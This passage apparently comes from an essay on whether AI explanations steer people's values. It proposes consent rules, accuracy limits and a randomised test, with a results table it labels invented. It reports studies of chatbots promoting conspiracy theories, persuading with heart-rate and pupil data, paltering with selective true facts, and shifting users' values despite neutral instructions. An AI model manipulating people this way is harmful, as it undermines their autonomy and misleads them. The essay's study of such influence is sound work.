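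The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Someone who is exhausted might gain less.

Newer work suggests that the type of question matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking both that question and what would happen if a step changed worked no better than the assumptions question alone. The question about changing a step reduced overreliance less on its own, though people considered it more helpful, so a company that chose between designs by user satisfaction could pick the less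 effective one. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that some studies have found cognitive forcing can make people defer to machines more.

Writing down one's values before reading an explanation has a benefit that these experiments didn't measure. If the woman first records a weight of 0.6, she can compare it with the weight she gives a month later. A warning that the system leans towards safety would then be easier to act on, because she would know how much her view had changed. But she may feel bound by a figure she made up on the spot, and the provider can use the record to tailor its reasons to her.

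### Using her values only with her agreement

A system can use her 0.6 honestly by putting it into the sum and reporting which option scores higher. It would be dishonest to reach a conclusion on other grounds and then present it in terms of what she cares about.

The second approach can be hard to spot. In one dilemma from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a parent must choose between a promotion and time with the children. One adviser recommends the promotion to a parent who puts family first, arguing that the extra money is a way to care for the children in the long run. That argument may be good, but an adviser that can support either option by appealing to family gives the parent no information about which option is better for the family.

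Researchers disagree about how much tailoring adds to persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that it plays a decisive role. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and its own personalised appeals raised donations in one study but not in the other. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tested personalisation.

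Even if tailoring has only a small effect, there is a case for asking permission, because tailoring can use information that a person never chose to give. When Wei and colleagues had their chatbot adapt to heart-rate and pupil data, people moved towards its position in 53% of conversations, compared with 26% when it didn't. The study was small, but few people would expect a chatbot to use data about their pupils to persuade them.

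A reasonable rule would let the system use facts about the woman's situation, such as the stairs in her house, without asking each time. The system would need her agreement before choosing reasons to match her values, and it would also have to offer her the untailored explanation. But some explanations will seem less relevant to people who don't agree to this tailoring.

### Requiring accuracy

None of these designs helps much if the system makes up facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple instruction could prevent this. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

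| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The accuracy instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left the debunking about as effective as before. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

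The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't promote the theory, and often argued against it after it began listing accurate facts. In the rest, it promoted the theory, but with about 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations where the model didn't promote the theory. Judging from the published averages, though, a little over half of the improvement came from weaker arguments in the conversations where it did.

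The model could still mislead people with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and describe how a chatbot can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. In the second experiment, which used the standard model, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation did.

Requiring accuracy does less to prevent steering on questions of values than on conspiracy theories. Fact-checking classified 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a model that used only true facts had difficulty defending them. The woman's choice is different because there are true facts on both sides. Suppose four favor moving and four favor staying, all equally relevant, and an explanation has room for three. All 56 possible selections would pass an accuracy check, including four that contain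 only facts for moving and four that contain only facts for staying.

Accurate historical summaries moved readers' opinions in Shu's experiment for much the same reason. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses the selective use of facts as its example of a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A persuader can also target people's values rather than the facts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed human persuaders in an experiment where persuaders could succeed by changing what people valued as well as what they knew.

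A developer could add a rule that the explanation as a whole must leave a fair impression. If the explanation is about a conspiracy theory, a fact-checker can compare that impression with the truth. But a fact-checker can't check how much weight the woman should give to independence, so the developer has to measure how explanations affect the weight people give to their values.

### A test that a developer could run

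Participants would advise an invented person on several choices between independence and safety, which avoids steering anyone's real decision about care. Everyone would get the same scores for each option, to keep changes in belief out of the results. Participants would state their weights at the start and then receive one of the following:

- no advice, only the scores
- a verdict
- reasons without a verdict
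- a verdict with reasons
- questions that raise the same considerations as the reasons, since people in Danry's experiment reasoned better with questions than with statements

Within each of the last four conditions, a coin toss would decide whether the material favoured home care or residential care, making nine groups in all. The developer's system would write the material in its usual style, and readers who hadn't been told which option it was meant to favour would try to identify it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* required such readers to identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time.

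The main result is again the gap between people who received opposite material, this time in their average weight on independence.

Because chance decided who got which material, a gap between the groups beyond ordinary sampling error must come from the material. We should expect some gap straight after one-sided reasons, since the groups have heard different things. It matters more whether the gap lasts and carries over to new cases, so about three weeks later participants would state their weights again on new cases, without the system. The researchers would then disclose everything, including the coin toss, what the developer had rewarded in training and the material that the other group saw. Participants would then decide whether to keep their weights or change them.

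Here is an invented set of results.

| When measured | After material for home care | After material for residential care | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Straight after | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Three weeks later | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| After full disclosure | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

If the developer had set a limit of 0.05 in advance, this system would fail. Disclosure almost closed the 0.07 gap, but ordinary users never get that disclosure, so the gap would remain for them.

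The last row also addresses a weakness in asking individuals whether they stand by their values. Everyone in both groups might sincerely re-endorse their new weight after full disclosure. But if the groups still differed by 0.12, the coin toss that assigned people to groups would have determined what many of them now endorsed. Researchers can detect this by comparing the groups, but a participant can't detect it from their own case.

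The other comparisons separate the possible causes.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite verdicts, without reasons | Deference | A gap above the limit three weeks later |
| Verdict with reasons, against verdict alone | What the reasons add | A wider gap, with no better grasp of the opposing case |
| Verdict with reasons, against reasons alone | What the verdict adds | A wider gap from the same reasons |
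| Questions, against reasons alone | The effect of asking instead of telling | A wider gap from questions |
| Both directions averaged, against no advice | A drift that is the same whichever option the material favours | A difference above the limit three weeks later |
| After disclosure, against before | Whether people can undo the influence once they know of it | A gap that stays above the limit |

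The group without advice is there to catch shifts that the gap would miss. If the system made everyone equally more attached to independence, whichever option it favoured, the gap would be zero. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found a shift of this kind in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They had 200 Americans advise people on real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a thinking partner, recommend nothing and advocate no values. Others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Relative to the readers, those who talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal goals such as achievement, and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Their ratings of the chatbot didn't predict who shifted.

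The drift had nearly disappeared by the next task, so a questionnaire given only right after the conversation would have made the effect look more serious than it was.

The researchers would measure how well participants understand the other side by asking them to write the best case for the option they rejected. People who favour that option would rate the answers without knowing which material each writer had received. If participants who read an explanation did worse than those who got no advice, the explanation narrowed their view, even if their weights didn't change. An explanation should also fail if it leaves people no better informed than the scores alone would. Otherwise, a developer could pass by saying nothing useful.

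To pass, the developer has to show that the gap is below the limit, not just that it isn't statistically significant. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.15 after adjusting for their starting weights, this takes about 155 people in each group, or 1,400 in all, before allowing for dropouts. A large company can afford that, but a small one probably can't.

The test would still miss influence that builds up over months of daily use. To look for that, a company could randomly assign consenting users to the old or new style of explanation and periodically ask both groups about their weights.

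### Whether any explanation can be neutral

A critic could say that it is impossible to explain without steering, because every explanation puts one consideration first and leaves others out. Even Rahman's thinking partners influenced people. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept this point for politics, arguing that even moderate views are a position and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways of getting closer to neutrality.

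*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect, the second of which he thought impossible. A developer can achieve something like neutrality of aim by not rewarding a system for moving people towards either option. The developer can't guarantee that explanations will have no effect on what people value, but it can measure the effect and choose the design with the smaller one, such as a design with a gap of 0.02 over one with a gap of 0.12.

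Neutrality also isn't always desirable. Fisher and colleagues warn that giving opposing views equal space can make a weak view look credible. The man who kept waking his live-in carer, for example, doesn't need to hear the best case for ringing at night. The designs in this section suit choices on which reasonable people disagree. Deciding which choices those are is a moral judgement, so the developer should publish that judgement where others can challenge it.

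### Whether holding back is paternalistic or useless

The opposite complaint is that a system which knows a great deal about care should give the woman its opinion. If the system withholds that opinion to avoid influencing her, it treats her as too fragile to hear it. It may also leave her to the influence of whoever presses her hardest, such as a son who wants the matter settled.

This is a good objection to refusing. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe and fair, but poor for usefulness and user control. The objection is much weaker against the rewritten explanation, which gives her more information than the original did and still answers her question once she supplies a weight. If she asks what the system would choose, withholding the answer would be paternalistic, so the system can tell her as long as it states the weights it used: "I would choose residential care if safety counts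 for 80 percent, but home care at your own weights."

People also differ in how much advice they want. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or openly gave none on some decisions. When the AI was selective, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of its advice, apparently because they found it less tiring, while others tended to accept less. The AI skipped decisions at random, so better timing can't explain the difference.

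The woman may well be confident about her own priorities but unsure about fall statistics. If the result from finance also applies here, the system should volunteer the statistics and give its opinion on what matters most only if she asks.
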